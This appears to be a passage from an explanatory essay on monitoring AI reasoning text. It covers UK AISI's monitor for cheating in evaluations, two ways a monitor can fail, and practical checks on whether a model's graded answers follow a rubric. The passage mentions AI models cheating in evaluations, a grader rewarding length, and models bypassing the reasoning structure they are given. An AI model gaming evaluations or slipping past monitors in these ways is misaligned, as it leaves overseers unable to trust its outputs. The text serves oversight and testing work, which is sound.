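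UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, the institute compared its findings with examples that staff had found by hand. It reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Monitors can also read actions and outputs, so this is evidence for the value of imperfect monitors in general, not for reasoning text in particular.

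Evidence about the reasoning text is mixed but encouraging for hard tasks. In Boppana and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text revealed the answer promptly on hard science questions but only late on recall questions. In the expert-hint study, 73% of the selected reasoning texts mentioned the expert, though a mention doesn't show that the hint changed the answer.

According to Li and colleagues' summary, Usman Anwar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a monitor can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, or the monitor may not make good use of information that is there. The jury that accepted the null-character claim had the information it needed but didn't use it well. A checklist with only True and False marks lacks relevant information, because eight marks can't show that the grader was rewarding length. A free-text field for reasons gives a monitor more information,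 even if the reasons are incomplete.

Stronger monitors should reduce the second kind of failure. Li and colleagues accept this, but point out that once monitors outperform people, agreement with human labels no longer measures how good they are. Other evidence would be needed, such as running a claimed exploit to see whether it works.

The case for using imperfect reasoning text is convincing for monitoring, where catching some incidents is better than catching none, but much weaker for explaining a single decision. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) covers three kinds of oversight. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes them as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator has to explain one particular incident, so it helps her little to know that the written reasons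 are right most of the time.

### Checks a builder can run

The simplest check is to apply the decision rule in code to every structure and compare the result with the model's answer. This needs no edits and works on live traffic. For Qwen-3 14B, it would flag about 180 of every 1,000 chemistry gradings, which a person could then review. Answers that the program can't read should go into a separate log, because they indicate a formatting problem. If the coded result becomes the official answer, recording the model's own answer from time to time is still useful, because frequent disagreement may mean that the rubric leaves out something the model responds to.

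Edits need their own test, because a model's answers can agree with its unedited structures without reliably following edited ones. A builder can take a sample of cases, try a correct and a false structure on each, and report separately how often the answer follows each kind. An edit that leaves the count unchanged makes a useful control. With 100 edits, a follow rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 400 edits about 4. The test cases should resemble the ones that users will correct, since follow rates vary so much between tasks.

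Measuring accuracy without the structure shows whether the model has another way to reach the answer. If the model does well without it, as models did on the fact-checking task, edits to the structure need especially careful testing because the model may be bypassing it. A low score doesn't rule out bypassing. If accuracy falls when the structure is added, the builder should look for unreadable output or a decision rule that the instructions never state.

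A monitor that reads the reasoning text needs to be tested on new cases with known outcomes and compared with a rule that uses only the final answer. If the two do equally well, the test gives no evidence that the reasoning text helps.

Finally, the template can include a field just before the answer where the model can flag any item it judges wrong and explain why. The builder can test this by introducing errors into the checklist, which a capable model should flag. An empty field doesn't prove agreement, but together with the coded rule it makes it easy to find answers that depart from the checklist without explanation. For example, if four items are marked True but the model writes a grade of 3 and leaves the field empty, the software should send that sheet to the teacher before the student sees the grade.
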